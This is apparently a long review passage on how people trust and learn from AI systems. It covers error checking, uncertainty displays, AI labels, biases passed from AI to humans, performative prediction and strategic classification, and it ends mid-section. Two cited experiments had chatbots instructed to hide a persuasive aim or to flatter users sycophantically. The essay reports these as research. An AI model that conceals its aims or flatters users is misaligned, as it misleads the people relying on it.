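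Users of a good chatbot encounter far fewer errors than those participants did, which is good for them overall but gives them less to learn from. Suppose one answer in 200 is wrong, and a user checks a random tenth of the answers and catches every error in those. The user will find an error about once in 2,000 answers, or once every 100 days at 20 answers a day. If one answer in ten were wrong, the same user would find an error about every five days.

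After 2,000 answers, the user has checked 200. If each answer has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 were right is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. A system that made twice as many errors would still pass all 200 checks about 13% of the time, so passing every check is weak evidence about which of the two systems the user has.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. If one answer in 200 is wrong, a two-minute check is worth making only if a mistake would waste more than 400 minutes, so people can reasonably skip it for most everyday questions. Rare errors also make it hard to learn where the system is weak. If most of them concerned drug interactions, a user who encountered three or four errors a year might take a long time to notice the pattern.

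### Confidence scores and explanations

A system could help users by showing which answers are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the same medical questions and answers. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw the main claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty about it.

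Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out. The map of arguments left agreement unchanged, but participants who saw it checked less, clicking on a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information. None of the three displays made people's decisions more accurate.

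Villavicencio and colleagues tested the uncertainty scores that models commonly give, which are often too confident. They wanted realistic scores, so they deliberately did not select answers with good ones. More accurate scores might have helped more.

Wording can also make people trust an answer less. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI said "I'm not sure, but...", while the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." had less effect. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned and disputed hedged answers more often than unhedged ones. The hedging may not have caused the doubts, since a model may hedge more on questions that users already find contentious.

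The evidence on explanations is also mixed. Biswas and Lin report that earlier experiments found explanations can increase reliance without improving joint decisions. Access to sources can help people notice wrong answers, they report, but citations can also raise trust even when they do little to support a claim. An explanation is probably most useful when the reader can use it to find a mistake, and may otherwise just make the system seem more competent.

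### AI labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling people this makes them harder to persuade. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by about the same amount with a prominent "AI-generated" label (13.1 points on a 100-point scale) as with no notice (12.6 points).

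A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The label probably had so little effect because at least 98% of each group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

It is less clear whether the people who read the instructions made better judgements. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and the experiment measured how much people changed their views without assessing how much the arguments justified changing them. If the facts were right, some participants may have gone from relying on the chatbot too much to relying on it too little. The full disclosure also depends on a campaign describing its own chatbot honestly.

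In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a model about a real personal conflict. The model was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered one measure of trust by 0.18 standard deviations and another by 0.11. This warning did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

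Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the system without reducing its influence. But the effects on trust were also small, and the experiment was not precise enough to rule out an equally small effect on people's confidence that they were right. The results are stronger evidence that these warnings do little than that they affect trust and influence differently.

Labels on finished writing and pictures have had clearer effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that people thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true and whether or not an AI had written them. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they used AI. More than 3,000 people took part,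 and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that trust fell whether or not they had already suspected AI use.

These results are compatible with the chatbot experiments because the labels disclose different things. Chatbot users already know what they are talking to, but people reading a headline often don't know who wrote it. Someone who learns that a colleague used AI may think less of the colleague, even if they had already guessed.

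A label can also affect the items that don't carry one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people trusted Airbnb profiles less if they believed an AI had written them, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. It also describes research on credibility warnings, in which items without a warning seemed more credible because others had one. If AI labels work the same way, labelling only some machine-written articles could make people trust the unlabelled ones too much.

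### When users correct the system

People who correct an AI system also form an impression of whether it is improving. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, using simulated systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which the system had tried to mark human faces. Some said only whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The researchers falsely told about half of the participants that the system learned from their feedback between rounds.

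On average, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Being told that it was learning made no significant difference. Those who corrected the boxes were more likely to think it had got worse, but their accuracy estimates and their trust did not differ significantly from the other group's. According to the paper's summary, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. This experiment only weakly supports that claim, though an earlier study by the same team found both effects.

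The next two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted passages into history and computer science. Some participants could change which words the system treated as important. This time people thought the system became more accurate, although its accuracy again stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting plain errors makes them memorable, whereas choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion and leads people to agree with the system.

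That explanation is uncertain because the tasks differed in other ways, and because the rise did not depend significantly on what kind of feedback people gave or whether they gave any. People who gave no feedback had no reason to expect the system to learn. The experiments do show that users can be wrong in either direction about whether a system is improving, so a developer who asks users whether their corrections have helped may get a wrong answer.

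### What people say and what they do

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 US adults, found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. But the share who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time had barely changed, at 21%.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) seems to show much more trust than Quinnipiac University's survey. In NORC's November 2025 survey of 1,090 US adults, 5% had a lot of trust in information from AI and another 45% had some. Much of the gap comes from how the two organisations group answers. Quinnipiac counts the 49% who trust AI "only some of the time" among the doubters, while NORC counts "some trust" as trust. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that wording also matters in surveys of general attitudes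 to AI, where many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

In the NORC survey, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who had never used it. The other 20% of daily users used AI despite having little or no trust in its information. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a single survey can't show whether use builds trust or people who trust AI use it more.

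People who use AI without always trusting it aren't necessarily being inconsistent. Someone can use a chatbot to draft an email or find a starting point for research without believing everything it writes, and trusting it only some of the time may match how reliable it is. The survey questions were about AI information in general, so the results can't show whether people trust the answers that are correct.

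Quinnipiac University also asked people to imagine an AI tool that was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human involved, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. The pollsters interpret this as a lack of trust in AI. It could also be a reasonable wish for a second opinion, though that helps only if the human corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

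## How repeated use changes people's own judgement

After accepting many answers from an AI system, a person may start to judge cases differently even before seeing what the AI suggests. This matters more for a feedback loop than accepting a single answer, which can leave the person's later judgement unchanged. A change in judgement can affect everything the person later writes, rates or decides, including work done without AI.

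The weight on advice can miss this kind of learning. Suppose an AI system keeps overestimating journey times, and after a month a person's first guess for a journey has risen from 40 minutes to 55. If the AI then says 60 and the person stays at 55, the weight on advice is 0, although the AI has already raised the person's first guess by 15 minutes. To detect this change, researchers have to record people's judgements before they see each answer, or remove the AI and check whether the change persists.

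### Judging faces with a biased network

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, recorded people's judgements before each answer in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and participants decided whether its faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces, taken from an earlier study, were blends of sad and happy photographs in known proportions. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants called 53% of all the arrays more sad.

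The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, on these 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new arrays, and it classified 65% as more sad when only half were.

Another 50 people judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged 300 more, seeing the network's answer after giving their own, and changed their minds in 33% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their first answers also shifted, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer to the same array. The share they first called more sad rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. It averaged 56.3%, or about 19 more "more sad" answers per person than if they had kept to their earlier rate of 49.9%.

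Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied 100 answers from the original group and then judged ten new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original group's 53%. When another 50 people worked with these participants' answers, the share of their own first answers that were "more sad" barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%, and did not rise over the session.

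### Why noisy answers make a classifier more biased

The network was more biased than the people it learned from because their answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. Only 63% of their answers were correct. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the same network on labels with different amounts of noise. In the table, bias is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%.

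| Labels used for training | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers with a small bias added | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with the same small bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last row is the easiest to explain. If the labels are random, the faces contain no information about them, and all the network can learn is that 53% of the labels are "more sad". Suppose it gives that answer for a share q of the arrays. The share of labels it matches is then

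0.53q + 0.47(1 − q) = 0.47 + 0.06q

This is highest when q is 1, so the network does best by answering "more sad" every time. It did that and matched 53% of the labels.

When nearly all the labels are correct, the network does much better by following the faces, and the bias stays at three points. The participants' answers fall between these extremes. If 55 in 100 people would call a difficult array more sad, the network can match the most answers by calling every array like it more sad. The bias grows because the network chooses the more likely answer every time, and the same thing happens when preference learning turns raters' mild preference into a chatbot's strong tendency.

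### The effect of calling it an AI

The network's answers were more biased and more consistent than the human ones, and participants also knew that they came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot recruited two more groups of 50 to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label. One group worked with the network but believed it was a person, and the other worked with human answers but believed they came from an AI.

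| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 (not significant) |

The label had a much larger effect than the actual source on whether people changed an answer they had just given. When they thought an AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, whether the other answer really came from an AI or not. The actual source seems to have mattered more for people's first answers, though the label also contributed as the session went on. So people may accept an answer largely because of what they think of its source, but learn a bias largely from the pattern in the answers. With only 50 people in each group, the exact sizes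 of these effects are uncertain.

### Learning from accurate and inaccurate algorithms

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After 30 attempts alone, they made 30 with each of three algorithms, whose behaviour the researchers had written by hand. One was always right, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made random errors of about the same average size.

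Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, participants gave their own and decided how much weight to put on the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. With the accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, an increase equal to about a twelfth of the algorithm's own bias. The algorithm with random errors did not make them significantly more biased.

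Longer exposure to a single algorithm had larger effects. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, five blocks with the biased algorithm produced an average bias of 5.0 points, while five blocks with the accurate one reduced people's errors by 3.6 points.

Participants in Glickman and Sharot's procedure may have been reasonable to learn from the biased algorithm, because its answers were the only feedback they received. Someone who keeps estimating 50% and keeps seeing the algorithm answer 75% has some reason to aim higher, particularly if they expect a computer to be good at counting dots. Glickman and Sharot say that this kind of updating could be perfectly rational. But people can't tell a correction from a bias unless they have another way to find out the right answer.

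Participants also seemed to misjudge how much each algorithm had affected them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher than the biased one's, although the actual influence did not differ by the researchers' two measures. Comparing actual influence is difficult because it means setting an increase in bias against a reduction in error, with no natural way to convert one into the other. Some people may also have based their ratings on the weight they had chosen to give each algorithm, without considering whether their own estimates had changed. The result is fairly good evidence that people underestimate a biased algorithm's influence relative to an accurate one's, but it doesn't show that they notice no influence at all.

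### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes images from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men, whereas men of all races made up about 44% of financial managers in the United States.

Before and after seeing these images, 50 participants looked at 100 sets of six photographs of real people and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set contained a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and black. In between, participants saw 100 screens, each showing three of the generated images for 1.5 seconds. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group of 50 who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

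This experiment is closer to ordinary life than the one with moving dots, and Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up replicated it. But it compared the AI images with abstract patterns, so we don't know whether 300 stock photographs of white male managers would have had the same effect. It also measured people's choices immediately after they saw an unusually concentrated series of images, all generated from the same short prompt.

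### After the AI is switched off

In the face and dot experiments, people kept seeing the algorithm's answers, so the results can't show whether the bias would have lasted without them. Glickman and Sharot leave that question open. Vicente and Matute (2023) had already examined it over short periods in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, the rule was that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive.

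A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but was wrong about all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In an experiment with 199 people, those who worked alone misclassified 6% of these ten samples, while those with the AI misclassified 35%. Both groups then judged 25 more samples without help. The people who had used the AI still got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% in the other group.

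Former AI users also extended the bias to new cases. Five of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. Former AI users classified these in the direction of the AI's error 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have been slow to take back control of the task, or may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results on the ambiguous samples seem to me to support the second explanation, since slowness alone would not obviously push people in the AI's direction.

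In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate on the 40/60 samples was 37% with the AI and still 33% after the researchers switched it off. Another group did the task alone first, but its error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was on, so practice gave these participants no visible protection. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent errors either, as 81% of participants in this experiment said they had spotted errors in its recommendations.

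These results are harder to defend as rational learning than the results with the dots, because participants already knew the correct rule and could apply it almost perfectly without help.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the procedure and tested whether a warning at the start would help. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the bias weakened but persisted after the AI was turned off. People who got no warning misclassified 35% of the critical samples with the AI and 24% without it. Those who read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes misclassified 32% and then 15%. People who never had the AI misclassified 4% and then 6%.

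Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over, because the warned group's later errors did not differ significantly from those of people who never had the AI. But the warned group's errors also did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's, and that comparison tests the warning more directly. The second experiment, with 198 people, supports the conclusion better because the warned group made fewer errors overall. Neither experiment showed that the warning stopped people from extending the bias to ambiguous samples.

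The second and third experiments took about 14 minutes on average, so "after the AI" here means a few minutes later. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study from real work, in which Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. This suggests that the effect extends beyond invented diseases, but a single case study can't show how common it is.

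### Advice from language models

A language model can pass on a bias through its wording and arguments as well as through yes-or-no answers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to match photographs of strangers. Without advice, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. This tendency grew stronger when they received advice that followed the stereotypes and reversed when the advice contradicted them.

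In the first two experiments, the "AI" highlighted traits that the researchers had selected. In the other two, participants read character descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written around chosen traits, and the same pattern appeared. Stereotyped advice generally had more effect than advice that went against the stereotype. In the second experiment, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in stereotyped recommendations and 29% of the bias in the others.

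Because the advice stayed on the screen while people chose, these experiments show that people accept biased advice, but not whether that advice changed their first impression of the next case.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring a lasting change. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues while a language model suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their own attitudes had moved towards the model's position. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, which fits the finding from the dot experiment. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the suggestions could affect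 even the views of people who ignored them.

A change of opinion about one issue is narrower than a new way of judging faces or cells. It might happen because the person considered an argument for the first time, and the survey alone can't show whether they now think differently about other questions.

### Whether the effect grows over many rounds

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into much larger ones. But their experiments covered only one round, in which bias passed from people to a network and then to other people. Nobody trained a second network on the answers of those who had worked with the first, though it might well have been more biased still. However, people in the original group became less biased with practice, calling 57% of the arrays more sad in the first block and 52% after that, so a bias might fade between rounds if people spent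 enough time working alone.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that biases "compound across generations" of models as people's altered decisions enter the training data. They cite evidence that many biases are stronger in newer models, and that participants in hiring experiments adopted a model's preferences. Both findings are relevant, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and neither finding shows a bias passing from a model to its users and then into the next model.

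The best test over several generations concerns a useful habit. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, organised 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Players earned points by moving through a network of links, and the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had learned this strategy by trial and error. All later players were human, and each chose someone from the previous generation to learn from after seeing the candidates' scores.

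Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, human players were still using it in the last generation, four steps after the machines had gone. In the other six, it spread to people but then died out. Many of those who used the strategy could explain it in writing, so they had apparently understood it.

Unlike the people judging the sad and happy faces, these players could see who had scored well. In a computer simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machines' advantage did not last if players learned from a random member of the previous generation. Visible results may therefore help good habits survive and bad ones disappear. However, the machines never learned from the people, so this was a long chain of human learning, not a closed feedback loop.

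Outside the laboratory, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs of AI bias in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro compared the community's forecasts with those of three language models on 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant additional movement towards the models' answers.

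This is weak evidence against an effect. Spiro calculated that the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The later forecasts were made just after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and the three models were not yet available. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and were more accurate than any of the models.

Spiro's results do illustrate how easily researchers could mistake a shared bias for AI influence. Before ChatGPT was released, the community's errors across five subject areas already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Five areas are too few for a precise estimate, but ChatGPT can't have caused this earlier resemblance. Spiro attributes it to the models having learned existing human biases from their training data.

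## Predictions that change what they predict

A bank's forecast of a borrower's chance of default can affect the outcome through the interest rate, whereas a forecast on a website like Metaculus probably has little effect on the event it is about. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 10% chance of default, which would be right at the ordinary rate. The bank charges risky applicants more, and the higher rate raises this applicant's chance of default to 14%. If the bank retrains the model on these loans, the model will predict 14% for similar applicants, and the bank may charge them even more.

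*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses a loan example like this one to introduce predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bank could deal with this part of the problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate. It is harder to deal with applicants who rearrange their finances because they know a model will assess them.

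A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can give them extra care. If the care works, the patients stay well and the prediction turns out wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a high risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. Judging the models only by accuracy therefore makes the harmful one look better than the helpful one.

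The problem is much older than machine learning. According to a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself, because people would act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that forecasting a vote share of ŷ for a candidate produces an actual share of 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 40% would then be wrong, because the candidate would get 50%, but a forecast of 60% would come true.

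### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea from single forecasts to trained models. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, z for one case (a person's recorded features and the outcome), and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, which measures the model's error on that case. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from using model θ.

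The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model, θ_S, has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that θ_S produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

A performatively optimal model, θ_O, has the lowest performative risk:

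θ_O = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The two formulas differ only in where the data come from. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model, including those nobody has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give the developer a reason to change them, even if a better model exists.

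### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect on the coin and ε is the effect of the prediction.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2, and measure loss by the squared error. The best fit to the data that a model θ produces is then

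θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2θ

Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to the stable model at 0.25. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6, or about 0.333. The table shows what happens when X is +1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
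| After two | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are wrong by almost seven percentage points, while the stable model's are exactly right. The optimal model still has a lower loss because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. Even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.1875 on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, but only 0.1789 on one that lands heads 76.7% of the time. The optimal model's exaggeration adds 0.0044 to that, for a total loss of 0.1833.

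Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing the loss by learning, which means fitting the data as they are, and by steering, which means changing the data so they are easier to predict. On the stable model's data, the optimal model would do worse than the stable one, with a loss of 0.1944, so its whole advantage comes from steering. If the coin stands for people's behaviour, the model that makes people more predictable gets the best score, whether or not the change is good for them.

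Ordinary retraining leads to the stable model here, not the optimal one. If a developer started at the optimum of 0.333, the next round would give 0.267 and later rounds would approach 0.25. But a company that tested different versions on separate groups of users and kept the most accurate one could end up near 0.333 without anyone intending to influence people. The stable model also influences the coin, raising the chance of heads from 70% to 75%. Checking its forecasts against the outcomes would not reveal this, because they match.

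### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. Movement is measured in earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, a sharply curved loss keeps the model from moving far when the data shift, so retraining settles down if people respond weakly enough.

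Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance falls to a fifth of its previous value each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model is close to every optimal one if ε is small and the loss does not depend too strongly on the data.

If people respond abruptly to predictions, there may be no stable model. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples works like a traffic app that predicts congestion on a road on a scale from 0 to 1. Every driver avoids the road if the prediction is at least 0.5, and otherwise they all take it and it jams. After a jam, the retrained model predicts 1, so the road empties. The next model predicts 0, so the road jams again, and the cycle repeats forever. Even when people respond gradually and the effects of predictions are very small, retraining can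 fail to converge if the loss is not curved enough.

The theorem covers weak influence, but recommender systems may strongly influence what people watch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines this case. Suppose the average time people spend watching a video is a × quality + b × predicted time, because the platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the platform's influence dominates, yet the predictions still converge to quality. The gap between predictions and quality shrinks by 10% with each retraining and falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

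If b is greater than 1, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge again. The final predictions are then wrong, but they still rank the videos by quality.

But the ranking is only reliable if the platform's influence is equally strong for every video. Hardt's equations also cover unequal influence. Suppose a video has a quality term of 1 and a b of 0.5. Its prediction settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The prediction for a better video, with a quality term of 1.5 and a b of 0.1, settles at 1.5/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.67, so the worse video ranks higher.

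### Changing yourself to suit the model

Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their features to get a better decision. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes the standard version as a game in which the decision-maker announces a rule and each person then changes their features if they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

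Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, a loan is worth $100 to each applicant, and raising a score costs $2 a point. Everyone who starts between 550 and 600 will pay to reach 600. The bank can respond by raising the threshold to 650, which is worth reaching only for people who start above 600. It now lends to the people it originally wanted, but those who started between 600 and 650 have to spend up to $100 to qualify, even though they already met the original threshold.

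In the terms of performative prediction, the distribution map here gives the population after each person has changed their features in the way that is best for them, with their original outcome unchanged. The performatively optimal rule is the best one for a bank that sets its rule first and correctly anticipates how applicants will respond.

If we keep the old outcome, we assume that people only game the rule, as a student does by switching schools to get a higher class rank. Podimata contrasts gaming with genuine improvement, such as studying more. A good rule would reward studying and ignore switching schools, so its designer needs to know which features cause the outcome and which are only correlated with it.

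The standard model also assumes that people know the rule, an assumption Podimata calls far from the truth. Job applicants, for example, usually have to guess what an AI system is selecting for. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* describes 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. Candidates consistently emphasised their analytical traits when they believed an AI was evaluating them. They gave less weight to emotional intelligence, creativity and intuition, according to the University of St.Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*.

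These candidates were acting on a general belief about AI, which may have been wrong about the particular system. This fits poorly with the theory, which assumes that the data depend on the model's parameters. If people respond only to the words "an AI will assess you", changing the model won't change their behaviour until they hear about the change.

### A predictor that predicts nothing

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people respond to a supposed AI prediction when no AI has made one. Their four online studies, with 1,305 participants, were based on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical thought experiment about rational choice. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B.

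The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted whether they would take only Box B or both boxes. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and was empty otherwise. Participants knew their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes would always earn them a dollar more than taking only Box B. Someone might still take only Box B if they see their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

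In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B, compared with 26% of a group who believed a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random device. Across both studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 15% of people would take only Box B anyway, multiplying the odds by 3.39 raises the share to about 37%.

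Naito and Shirado attribute the result to a shift towards treating one's own choice as evidence. But participants in the second study thought, on average, that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, even someone who reasons this way should expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes. Taking only Box B is the better bet only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Those who took only Box B did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the others did, so their stated beliefs don't fully explain their choices. A poor understanding of AI doesn't seem to explain them either, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B.

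Human predictors had a stronger effect than AI predictors in the third study, in which 303 people read three imaginary scenarios. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. The participants then chose whether to accept another interview. Across the scenarios, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's prediction. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, though these choices involved no real money.

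In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. For about half, the system always predicted they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the system never changed. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might have concluded that it was learning about its users.

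Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but I think learning from earlier rounds is a simpler explanation. The accuracy rose mainly among people for whom the system always predicted both boxes, so Box B was always empty. They had a good reason to start taking the dollar in Box A, whatever they thought of the AI. The study had no group that played repeatedly against a random device, so it can't separate this kind of learning from belief in the prediction. However, 31% of these participants still took only Box B in the last round, about twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study.

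### House prices and school dropouts

Zillow, an American property website, is one of the few cases where researchers have measured each step of a closed feedback loop. Its algorithm estimates the value of about 104 million homes. Sellers and buyers see the estimates, and the algorithm then uses the resulting prices to update its estimates. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) studied homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh.

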